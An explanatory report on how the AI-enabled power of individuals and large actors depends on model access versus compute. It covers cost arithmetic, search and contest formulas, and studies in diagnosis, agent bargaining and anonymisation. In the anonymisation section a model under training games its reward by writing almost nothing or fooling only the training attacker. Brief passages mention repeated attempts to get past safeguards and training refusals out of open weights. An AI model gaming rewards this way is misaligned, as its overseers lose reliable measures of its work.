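# Which kinds of AI-enabled power depend on model access and which on compute scale

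## What is the difference between having a model and having the compute to run it many times?

An AI model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large file of numbers plus a much smaller program that uses the numbers to turn one piece of text into another. Using a model requires both model access, meaning the ability to use it at all, and compute, meaning chips and the electricity to run them. A student and a large company can have access to the same model, but the company has much greater compute scale, meaning it can pay for far more total use of the model.

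Sharing a capable model also shares the power that comes from uses that need only one run. It may not share the power that comes from uses that need millions of runs, because most recipients cannot pay for that many.

### Weights, training and inference

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. Today's models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. Training sets the weights. A computer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, measures how badly the network predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a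 leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Inference is running a trained model to get output, as happens each time someone asks a chatbot a question. The weights normally stay fixed, so the billionth answer takes about as much arithmetic as the first.

Models handle text in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. A model can process the tokens of a question in parallel, but it writes its answer one token at a time, going through its weights again for each one. This is one reason companies charge more for output tokens than input tokens. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The customer never sees those tokens, but OpenAI bills them as output, so a two-line reply can cost as much as several pages.

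### Copying the weights and running the copies

Anyone can download Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Most take up about half a byte each, so the file is roughly 1.5 terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. A one-gigabit-per-second internet connection can transfer it in under four hours, and whoever supplied the copy still has the original. Copying a model this large is therefore far easier than training one, which is a major industrial project.

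A model can be stored on a hard drive, but to run it, the weights must sit in fast memory attached to the processors. The chips have to fetch the weights needed for each token, and a hard drive is far too slow for that. Kimi K3 takes up about two thirds of the memory of a server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips. NVIDIA writes that deploying Qwen3.8, a downloadable model from Alibaba with 2.4 trillion parameters, "requires data-center-scale accelerated compute". NVIDIA has an interest in saying so because it sells that equipment, but the size of the file supports the claim. Qwen3.8 uses only 95 billion of its parameters for any one token, which cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about 25. This does little to reduce the memory needed, since the next token may require a different set of parameters.

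An instance is one run of a model, working on its own task. Engineers usually load the model's weights once per server, or once per group of servers, and many instances share them. Each instance also needs its own memory, to hold the text of its task so far, and a share of the chips' time. A long document takes much more of both than a short question, and a server full of long documents has no room for another until one of them finishes. Running more instances at once then requires more servers and more electricity.

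Smaller models need less compute per instance. Some can run on a laptop, which may be enough for a person with one simple task. But someone who wants ten thousand instances still needs ten thousand times the memory and chip time of one, or has to wait while a single machine runs them in turn.

### Two forms of access

Most people reach a model through a company's service, either by using an app or by having their own software send requests over the internet. The company holds the weights and runs the chips, and the customer buys inference from it. This is by far the easier arrangement because the customer needs almost no hardware, but the company controls what the model will do and for whom. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the company, which makes the Claude models, sends many queries about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models when its safeguards flag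 them.

Customers can also lose access to a model offered as a service. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), the order did not demand a general shutdown, but the company suspended both models for every customer to comply. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), quotes the company's announcement that it "must abruptly disable" them. Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5. Until then, customers outside the US could not use that model even if they had money for inference.

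The alternative is open weights, where the developer publishes the model's trained numbers and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Moonshot did this in November 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model by number of parameters according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). People often call such models "open source", but developers usually withhold the training data and training code. As Bengio and colleagues point out, publication is irreversible. Users can modify the model, remove its safeguards and keep their data on their own machines, and the developer can't monitor them or recall the weights. This is part of why open weights became the subject of a public dispute in the United States in 2026.

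In a statement during that dispute, Anthropic described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good that costs nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". That compute costs little for a single question but makes up nearly the whole bill for a large job. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 but owns no server can rent one, or pay a hosting company that runs the model and charges by the token, much as Anthropic does for its own models. Somebody still has to pay for the chips, although open weights free the user from the developer's control and let hosting companies compete on price.

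### The cost of one run and of 300 million

A simple formula covers most of the arithmetic:

cost = number of targets × tokens per target × price per token

A target is anything the job must handle individually, such as a person, a document or a computer. The calculation applies the formula separately to input and output, because their prices differ, and adds the results.

Take one person who wants a model to read a 200-page file, perhaps the papers in a legal case, and pick out what matters. Anthropic's *PDF support* puts a typical page at 1,500 to 3,000 tokens of text. At 2,000 tokens a page the file has 400,000. Allow another 10,000 for the model's reasoning and its answer. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, in December 2026, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens:

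- Reading the file: 400,000 × $8 ÷ 1,000,000 = $3.20
- Reasoning and answering: 10,000 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.40
- Total: $3.60

(This assumes plain text. For a PDF, Anthropic also charges for an image of each page.)

Now suppose somebody wants the same done for 300 million people, each with a different 200-page file. The model has to read 120 trillion tokens, and the total cost is 300 million × $3.60, or $1.08 billion.

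That figure depends heavily on the choice of model. Anthropic sells cheaper models and halves its prices for batch jobs, where the customer can wait for the answers. Its cheapest current model, Haiku 5.5, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens if each request stays within 100,000 input tokens. A buyer can stay within that limit by splitting each file into five 40-page parts.

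| Model | One file | 300 million files | 300 million files at the batch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $3.60 | $1.08 billion | $540 million |
| Opus 5.5 | $1.80 | $540 million | $270 million |
| Haiku 5.5, each file in five parts | $0.045 | $13.5 million | $6.75 million |

The most expensive way of doing the large job costs 160 times as much as the cheapest. The cheapest way uses a weaker model and never puts the whole file in a single request, so it may well miss a contradiction between page 12 and page 180. But it might be good enough for crude sorting, and many organisations that could never raise a billion dollars could afford $6.75 million. Whether a use "needs" vast compute therefore depends a good deal on how well each target has to be handled, which the formula can't determine. The formula also doesn't cover how anyone would obtain 300 million files.

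The person with one file also gets a discount that the large buyer mostly does not. A service can store text it has already processed and reuse it, which Anthropic calls prompt caching. Storing the file raises the cost of the first reading from $3.20 to $4.00, but rereading it for each further question costs only 8 cents while it stays in storage. The large buyer has 300 million different files and can reuse little except the instructions.

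These are retail prices, but nobody can buy 120 trillion tokens through a standard account. Anthropic limits how many requests a customer may send, with higher limits for larger accounts, and customers who want to exceed the highest standard tier have to negotiate with its sales staff. The compute scale available to a buyer who relies on a service therefore depends on the seller's consent and spare capacity as well as on money. An actor with its own chips needs neither from a seller, and the last term of the formula is then the cost of producing a token, without the seller's margin.

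### Why the chips that train a model can run so many copies of it

The companies that train leading models already own or rent such chips. Training and inference use largely the same hardware, but inference takes less computation per token. Running a model on a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each weight in use. Training on a token takes about four more per weight, because the chips must also work backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change. By this standard approximation, chips that have trained a model on a given amount of text could process about three times as much text with the finished model in the same time.

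If a developer trained a model on 40 trillion tokens, the same chips could read all 300 million files, or 120 trillion tokens, in about the time the training took, which would be weeks or months. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the extra computation that long documents require, and writing uses the chips less efficiently than reading does. Even so, a developer that has finished a training run can switch its chips to inference and take on a job of this kind without buying new hardware. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the computing clusters he expects by about 2027 could run "millions of instances" of a model, working separately or together.

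How many copies of a model the chips can run depends on how much compute each task takes. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Toby Ord, 2025) considers a model that reaches a given level of performance only by using a hundred times more compute on every task. On the day the model is ready, its owner can therefore use it for only 1% as many tasks as an equally capable model that did not need the extra compute. Someone who has only downloaded the weights also needs a hundred times more compute per task, but doesn't have the developer's chips.

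## How can one tell whether a use of AI needs one run or millions?

Whether a use of AI needs one run or millions depends on how its value changes as the number of runs grows. If the tenth run adds almost nothing, anyone with access to the model can get nearly all of that value. If the ten-millionth run adds as much as the first, model access alone gives a person only a tiny part of it. The cost formula can't show whether doing a job 300 million times is worth more than doing it once, because it gives only the price for a chosen number of targets.

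Most AI uses that matter for power follow one of four patterns. These patterns are an analytical device, not an established taxonomy. Some uses fit two patterns, and a use can move from one to another.

### Value that levels off after a few runs

Take a tenant who wants to know which clauses of a lease could hurt them. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of noticing each harmful clause every time it reads the lease, and that each reading is independent of the others. One reading then finds 90% of the harmful clauses on average, two find 99% and three find 99.9%. In general, if each run captures a share s of whatever value is left,

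V(n) = M × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

where V(n) is the total value of n runs and M is the most the use can ever be worth. When s is large, V(n) gets close to M after a handful of runs. A landlord with a data centre could have a model read the same lease a million times and learn almost nothing that the tenant didn't learn from three readings.

In practice, the readings aren't independent. A model that misreads a clause because it is wrong about the law will probably misread it again, so the curve may flatten well short of M. The tenant would then gain more from a better model than from a fourth reading.

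Giving the model longer to reason within one run has a similar limit. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, returns diminish and performance stops improving past a certain number of tokens. That number depends on the task. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that extra inference helps most where someone can check the answer objectively, and where people would need a long time to do the work themselves. A deep mathematics problem might justify a thousand times the normal compute. On tasks like that, a richer user can buy a better answer from the same model, so extra compute may keep improving work on a difficult lawsuit long after it has stopped helping with a standard lease.

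### Value that adds up target by target

An agency that reads one person's messages learns mostly about that person and a few of their contacts. To learn about everyone, it has to read nearly everyone's. If each target is worth the same amount v,

V(n) = v × n

until the actor runs out of targets. If each run costs c, the agency gains v − c per target. When the first target is worth its cost, so is the last, and only the budget decides where the agency stops. The person with one 200-page file and the buyer with 300 million of them can use the same model, but the buyer gets 300 million times as much out of it.

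Targets rarely have equal value. An agency that wants to follow a few hundred political organisers, and already knows who they are, can watch only them. If v₁ is the value of watching the most valuable target, v₂ the next, and so on, the total value of n runs is v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ, which levels off after a few hundred runs. Watching the whole population is worthwhile when the agency doesn't know in advance whom to watch, or when it wants everybody to feel watched.

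### Search, where one success is enough

Somebody looking for a flaw in a program may need only one. If each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, then the chance that k runs all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the chance that a run succeeds is p = 0.001, one run will almost certainly fail, but ten thousand will almost certainly include a success. The costs below are calculated at $3.60 a run, the price of the long file.

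| Runs | Chance of at least one success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | $3.60 |
| 100 | 9.5% | $360 |
| 1,000 | 63% | $3,600 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | $36,000 |

If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is roughly k × p while that chance is small, so ten times as many runs give about ten times the chance. This approximation follows from the bounds in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). As the chance grows, each extra run adds less. It reaches about 63% after 1/p runs and 95% after about 3/p. A model that is ten times as likely to succeed on each run needs only a tenth as many runs, so up to a point an actor can make up for a weaker model with more compute, or for less compute with a stronger model.

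The lease formula applies here too, with p in place of s. Three runs of the tenant's model capture nearly all the value because s is 0.9. At p = 0.001, it takes several thousand runs, which a determined individual could still pay for. At one in a billion, even a 63% chance of success would cost $3.6 billion. Whether a search needs vast compute therefore depends on p, which the actor usually doesn't know beforehand.

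The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that there is a "perfect verifier", a check that always recognises a success. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) states both assumptions in its own analysis. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the check matters. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, attempt 128 mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. At least one answer was right for 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts each, and for 98.44% with 10,000. But someone still has to pick out the right answer. The researchers tried two methods, taking the most common answer and having another model score the answers, and the larger improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

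Extra runs are much more useful when results can be checked easily and reliably. An attacker can often test a software flaw on their own copy of the program, and a proof checker can confirm a formal proof in moments. Nobody has an equivalent check for a plan to win over a government minister, so generating ten thousand such plans may be little better than generating ten.

More runs don't help if p is zero. Brown and colleagues also tried eight models from an older family, Pythia, on competitive programming problems, and none solved any of them in 10,000 attempts at each. That many failures on one problem suggest that p is below about 0.03%, though they can't prove it is zero.

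Different tasks also have different values of p. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) checked the formula against data on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that researchers had repeatedly tried to get past models' safeguards. On each task, the chance that every attempt would fail dropped exponentially as the number of attempts grew, as the formula predicts. The average over many tasks usually improved much more slowly, because a few tasks were very hard.

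For example, suppose each run has a 0.1 chance of success against half of an actor's targets and a 0.0001 chance against the other half. With a hundred runs per target, the actor succeeds against nearly all of the easy half and 1% of the hard half, or about 50% overall. A thousand runs per target raise the total only to 55%, and ten thousand raise it to 82%. An attacker who will settle for any target can stop early, but one who must get into a particular well-protected target may need ten thousand runs or more.

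All of this assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences. That is roughly true of a failed proof, but a failed break-in can alert the defender, who may then lower p for every later attempt.

### Contests, where spending counts relative to an opponent

Two companies in a lawsuit can each have a model look for precedents and attack the other side's arguments. If one company doubles its effort, its chances of winning improve, but they may return to where they began if the other company does the same.

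Economists describe such situations with contest functions. As Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, explain, these give each side a probability of winning that rises with its own effort and falls with its opponents'. Researchers have applied them to lobbying, litigation, political campaigns and war. The most common form, for efforts e₁ and e₂, is

chance that side 1 wins = e₁^m ÷ (e₁^m + e₂^m)

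The exponent m sets how strongly relative spending affects the outcome. If one side spends ten times as much as the other, it wins 76% of the time when m is 0.5, 91% when m is 1 and 99.9% when m is 3. Multiplying both sides' spending by a thousand doesn't change these percentages.

A better model can enter the formula as a multiplier on effort. With m = 1, the chance becomes a₁e₁ ÷ (a₁e₁ + a₂e₂), where a₁ and a₂ measure how effective each side's effort is. Giving both sides the same model removes any difference between a₁ and a₂ that came from the model, but leaves e₁ and e₂ unchanged.

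The ratio of efforts is not the only possibility. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed that success sometimes depends on the difference between them:

chance that side 1 wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(k × (e₂ − e₁)))

Under Hirshleifer's difference formula with k = 0.04, one of the values he used, a side that spends 20 against 10 wins 60% of the time, but one that spends 200 against 100 wins 98% of the time. Under the ratio formula with m = 1, both would win 67% of the time. If the difference in spending determines the odds, cheaper compute can make a contest more one-sided even when it increases what both sides can buy by the same factor. Hirshleifer thought this form suited conflicts with refuges and imperfect information, where a side that spends nothing need not lose everything. Which form fits a particular contest between AI systems is an empirical question,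 and formal models of unequal contests can give quite different answers.

A use can also turn into a contest partway through. More runs add little after the first few when a tenant is reading the lease, but if the tenant sues the landlord, the value of more runs depends on how much the landlord spends on its own case.

### If compute were free, what would still stop the actor?

All four formulas assume that the actor can use what a run produces. Often that requires something else too, such as data, legal authority, an audience or physical force. A simple check is to ask what would still stop the actor if compute were free. If nothing would, compute was the limit, but if the agency still couldn't obtain people's messages, more chips wouldn't help it much.

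The check is based on an idea from economics. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from more pilots when it has run out of planes. He proposes asking what similarly limits the gains from more intelligence, and lists things that could hold back even a very capable AI, including missing data, the speed of experiments and of communication with people, and legal requirements.

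In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) turns this idea into a model of research in which machines do some of a project's tasks and people do the rest. In one example, a third of the budget goes on machines and other non-labour inputs, close to the share in US and OECD statistics. The machines then become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. If the tasks combine as a harmonic mean, an average in which the slowest tasks dominate, research becomes only 2.25 times as fast.

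The 2.25 is the product of two gains of 1.5, one because the machine tasks no longer hold up the project and the other because the money that paid for them can go to hiring more people. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need things like telescopes and buildings, the factor falls to 1.44. There are two reasons to use the harmonic mean. Amdahl's law, the standard rule for how much faster a computer system gets when one part of it speeds up, uses the same average, and Jones cites estimates from hundreds of research fields whose median is close to it.

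The limit rises a lot if AI can also take over people's tasks. In the same example, infinitely productive machines that take over 25% of the human tasks could speed up research by at most a factor of 4. If they take over 90%, the maximum is a factor of 225. These numbers are for research, and nobody has estimated them for a police force, but the same reasoning applies. An agency that can read every message instantly is still limited by how many officers it has to knock on doors, unless machines can do that too.

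The result of the check can also change. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by designing tools that collect the missing data. An actor without an audience today may be able to use AI to build one, in which case lacking that complementary input only delays the actor.

### What happens when compute gets cheaper?

The best-known model of how cheaper compute spreads AI capabilities comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. It is about training. An actor invests i dollars, which buy a number of arithmetic operations that depends on the price of hardware. Those operations produce a model whose performance depends on how good the training methods are. If fₕ turns dollars into operations and fₐ turns operations into performance, then

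performance = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Both functions improve over time. The cost of training a system to classify images in ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

This has two consequences. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance needs less investment, so more actors can reach it. The *performance effect* is that the same investment buys higher performance, so those who already spend the most can go further.

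Suppose that a capability appears once performance passes a threshold, and that a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual each keep their training budgets constant. As compute gets cheaper, the large developer passes the threshold first, then the company and finally the individual. By the time the individual has the capability, the developer can do things that neither of the others can.

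Pilz and colleagues describe two conditions that change this picture. If performance reaches a ceiling, as it has for recognising handwritten digits, the leader can't improve further and the others catch up. In zero-sum competition, even a slight lead can bring very large rewards. Their examples are financial trading and law.

In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues also assume that actors can use only AI models they have trained themselves. They later relax this assumption because companies can sell access or publish weights, and both give individuals the capability without the cost of training.

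The formula has no term for the number of instances, so two actors with equally good models count as equals even if one runs a single copy and the other runs a million. Pilz and colleagues mention this only in passing, noting that a leader near a performance ceiling could still use more or faster instances for defence.

The four patterns can fill part of that gap. Suppose a person with $100 and a large actor with $1 billion use the same model, and the price of a run falls from $1 to 10 cents.

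- **Reading a lease:** Both could already do this as well as the model allows, so nothing changes.
- **Watching 300 million people:** The person can now process 1,000 targets instead of 100. The large actor could already process everyone, but now pays $30 million instead of $300 million.
- **A search with p = 0.001:** The person's chance of success rises from 9.5% to 63%. The large actor was already almost certain to succeed.
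- **A contest in which the ratio counts:** The large actor can still run ten million times as many instances, and the odds stay the same.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* likewise argues that when companies compete to train models, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold if both sides benefit equally from a more efficient method. Cheaper inference therefore helps the smaller actor most in searches that were just beyond its budget, and far less in contests with larger actors.

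An actor large enough to train its own models has a further advantage. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* points out that an actor that doubles its compute can run twice as many copies and also train the model with twice as much compute, which should make each copy more productive. If prices stay stable, total output more than doubles.

### Where the main uses seem to belong

The patterns and the check for complementary inputs let one provisionally classify each of the main uses, though the evidence on a use may change its classification.

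| Use | How value grows with more runs | What could still stop the actor if compute were free | Provisional main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal analysis and self-protection | Levels off after a few runs | Missing documents, or no means of acting on the answer | Model access |
| Surveillance of a whole population | Adds up person by person | No data, no legal authority, too few people to act on the findings | Data and authority first, then compute scale |
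| Mass persuasion | Adds up person by person, and becomes a contest when opponents respond | No way to get people to see or join the conversation | Exposure |
| AI workforce | Adds up task by task, until tasks have to wait for one another | Physical work, approvals, lack of customers | Compute scale |
| Finding software flaws | Search | No access to the software, or no way to test a suspected flaw | Model quality when p is near zero, otherwise the number of runs |
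| Cyber attack against active defence | Contest | For the attacker, no route into the network; for the defender, no authority or time to install fixes | Spending relative to the opponent |

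## What can one person do with a single capable model?

One person with a leading model and a few dollars can do work that used to require a lawyer, a security consultant or a research assistant. Most of this work involves one document or problem at a time, so a few runs of the model are enough to get most of the value.

### Reading, advising and drafting

The table applies the same December 2026 prices and 2,000 tokens per page to some typical jobs. It uses 10 tokens per line of code, and all the token counts are rough estimates. As before, Haiku 5.5 reads the longer items in parts.

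| Job | Input tokens | Output tokens | Fable 5.2 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint or records request | 5,000 | 2,000 | $0.12 | under 1 cent |
| 20-page contract | 40,000 | 5,000 | $0.52 | under 1 cent |
| 200-page official file | 400,000 | 10,000 | $3.60 | about 5 cents |
| Program of 50,000 lines, read once | 500,000 | 20,000 | $4.80 | 6 cents |
| Archive of 10,000 pages | 20 million | 200,000 | $168 | $2.10 |

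A person with a contract or an official file can ask the model which terms could hurt them, which deadlines apply, or where two documents contradict each other. They can check in minutes whether the model's reading of a clause is right, but to find what it missed they would have to read the whole file. It may therefore be worth spending another 52 cents to run the file through the model again with a differently worded question.

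Leaked and public records can be much larger. The Panama Papers, a 2016 leak from a law firm in Panama, contained 11.5 million documents. Even at one page each, reading them all would cost about $184,000 with Fable 5.2 or $2,300 with Haiku 5.5. A reporter could sort the archive with Haiku and use Fable only for the few hundred documents that look interesting.

A model can also explain which laws apply to a dispute and how strong a case looks. The best-known risk is that it will cite cases that don't exist. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. A user can catch invented cases by looking each one up, but noticing that the model has missed a relevant case takes more legal knowledge.

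Drafting costs the least of the jobs in the table, and compute probably matters least for it. A model can cite the right law in a records request and word the request narrowly enough that an agency can't reject it as vague. The person still has to wait for an answer. US federal agencies have 20 working days to respond under the Freedom of Information Act, and they often take much longer.

Auditing one's own software is closer to a search. The model reads the code, suggests a flaw and writes a test that should trigger it. Because the test shows whether the flaw is real, extra runs are worth more than with a contract, and a careful audit might cost ten or a hundred times as much as one reading. Access can also be a problem, because Anthropic's safeguards divert some queries to weaker models, and these may include an honest owner's.

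### How well does a model analyse one hard case?

Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. It has to select which questions to ask and which tests to order, as a doctor would. Most medical AI processes all the symptoms and test results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

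Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier account of the same project, describe the test. The researchers took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and turned each into an interactive exercise:

1. The doctor or AI system sees a summary of two or three sentences.
2. It asks questions or orders specific tests. A second model, which holds the full case file, reveals only what a real clinician would learn from that request. If the file has no result for a test, this model makes up a plausible one, so that a missing result doesn't give away that the test was irrelevant.
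3. The doctor or system commits to one diagnosis.
4. A third model compares it with the published diagnosis and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same.

Physicians checked 508 of the second model's replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

MAI-DxO has an existing model play five roles in turn: one keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one monitors the cost, and one checks for errors. This takes more compute than asking the model a single question, but still only a modest number of runs per patient.

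In the October 2026 results, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The 2025 figures help separate the effect of using a better model from the effect of running it more. With the same plain instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 49.3% of the complex cases and its later model o3 solved 78.6%. Running o3 as a panel raised that to 79.9% in one configuration and 85.5% in the most accurate one. Switching models therefore added about 29 percentage points, and the panel added between 1 and 7. Part of the 29-point gain also came from extra compute, since o3 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4o doesn't.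 The panel helped other models more, adding an average of 11 points across models from several companies.

Doctors would compare better with the model in a hospital than they did in this study, where they worked alone, without the specialist teams that would often handle such cases. The simulated patient also answered every question clearly and in clinical language. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. So far, the results show skill at diagnosis in a simulation, but not whether patients do better.

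Other studies also found that models can diagnose well, though one found an important weakness. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a *Science* study in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of tasks, including real emergency department cases. It recommends such models for second opinions, to supplement a doctor's judgement. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* covers a test of 21 general-purpose models on 29 standard cases. All got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the other conditions that might explain the symptoms. That weakness matters for someone at home with a new symptom and no test results, because a list of possible conditions is most of what a model can offer at that stage.

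A person at home also can't order a scan or biopsy or write a prescription, so they still need a health system. Tests and visits cost much more than the model's reasoning. In the 2025 study, they came to an estimated $7,850 per case with o3 on its own and $7,184 with the most accurate version of MAI-DxO.

### Does a better model get better terms?

Bargaining with a seller differs from analysing a lease or a set of symptoms because the seller responds and may have a model too. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when AI agents (models that act on someone's behalf) bargain with each other over real goods.

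In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee had a budget of $100, and AI agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals for them without checking with them first. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The participants didn't know that the models differed. Afterwards they exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

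In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and, as a buyer, paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

The people with the weaker model mostly didn't notice. They rated their deals almost exactly as fair as people with the stronger model did (4.06 versus 4.05 on a scale where 4 is neutral). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for higher asking prices.

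This was a small experiment with little at stake, run among volunteers at one company, which charges more for the stronger model. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) notes that few studies have examined how an agent's abilities affect negotiations between consumers and businesses. Instructions may also matter more when people work on them. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), competitors repeatedly refined their agents' instructions over about 120,000 negotiations, and the results supported established principles from research on human bargaining.

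Still, *Project Deal* is direct evidence that a better model can give one side an advantage in a contest. A tenant who uses a weak free model to negotiate with a landlord who has a leading one may lose money without realising it. The experiment didn't test whether an agent does better with more compute.

### Rewriting text to remove clues

People can also use a model to reveal less about themselves in their writing. Someone who never names their city may mention a tram line, a local holiday and the price of a beer, and a language model can combine such clues to guess their location, age or occupation. Older anonymisation software deletes names, addresses and phone numbers but leaves these clues in place.

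The main alternative is adversarial anonymisation, which Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, describe as the strongest earlier defence. It repeats three steps:

1. A model plays the attacker. It guesses the writer's personal traits, gives its reasons and states how confident it is.
2. A model rewrites the text to remove the clues behind those guesses.
3. A model compares the new version with the original for meaning and readability.

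The process stops when the attacker has no guesses left or after a set number of rounds. Three rounds on a short post might use 5,000 input and 5,000 output tokens, which would cost 24 cents with Fable 5.2.

This has an obvious drawback if the model belongs to a company, because the person must send it the very text they want to keep private. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh therefore trained an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for a personal device, to do all three steps. During training, each rewrite earned a privacy score:

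privacy = α × (1 − share of traits the attacker still guesses) + β × (1 − attacker's average confidence in those guesses)

where α and β add up to 1. If the attacker can still guess two traits out of eight, with an average confidence of 60%, and α and β are both 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.575. The training reward combined this score with one for usefulness. A rewrite that lost too much meaning, or came out at less than half or more than twice the original length, got a penalty instead.

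The researchers added these rules because the model kept finding shortcuts. Without the length limit, it learned to avoid leaks by writing almost nothing. When they penalised only correct guesses, it kept the revealing clue but reworded it just enough to mislead the attacker used in training, so a stronger attacker could still recover the information. Similarly, a person who checks a post against a weak model could still be exposed by someone with a better one.

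GRASP balanced privacy against preserving meaning at least as well overall as adversarial anonymisation with larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. It also removed substantially more private information, at about 1% of the cost of GPT-4o, the model whose examples it learned from. The test texts came from invented profiles, so results on real people's posts may differ. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) also found that medium-sized models on the user's own hardware can perform about as well as commercial services. A person may therefore not need a leading model to anonymise text.

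Every anonymisation method has to give up some meaning for privacy. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) measured this trade-off at five increasingly strict levels. At each step, attackers guessed fewer traits correctly and the text became somewhat less useful, and the pattern was similar for all the commercial models tested. The middle levels struck the best balance, blocking many guesses while keeping most of the text's usefulness. For example, someone asking for advice about a rare illness can leave out the name of their town but still has to mention the illness.

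In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that rewriting a text isn't enough to hide personal details about its writer, because models can still infer them from what remains. They combine rewriting with a method that makes the attacker's model refuse to answer. The combination cuts the accuracy of the model's guesses from around 50% to below 5% on open models. However, the second method depends on the attacker using a model that will refuse, and anyone with the weights can try to train refusals out of it.

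Hiding personal details also doesn't hide writing style. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) treats the two as related but separate problems, and focuses on attackers who pool many posts from one account. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), all but one of the rewriting methods left a similar risk of identification on two of three collections of text. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that when a model is asked to write like somebody else, the imitation doesn't get past software that checks authorship.

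An attacker who pools a writer's posts needs only one identifying clue, so the risk to the writer grows with each post. Suppose each rewritten post still has a 2% chance of containing such a clue, independently of the others. By the search formula, the chance that at least one does is 18% after 10 posts and 98% after 200.

### Data that others already hold

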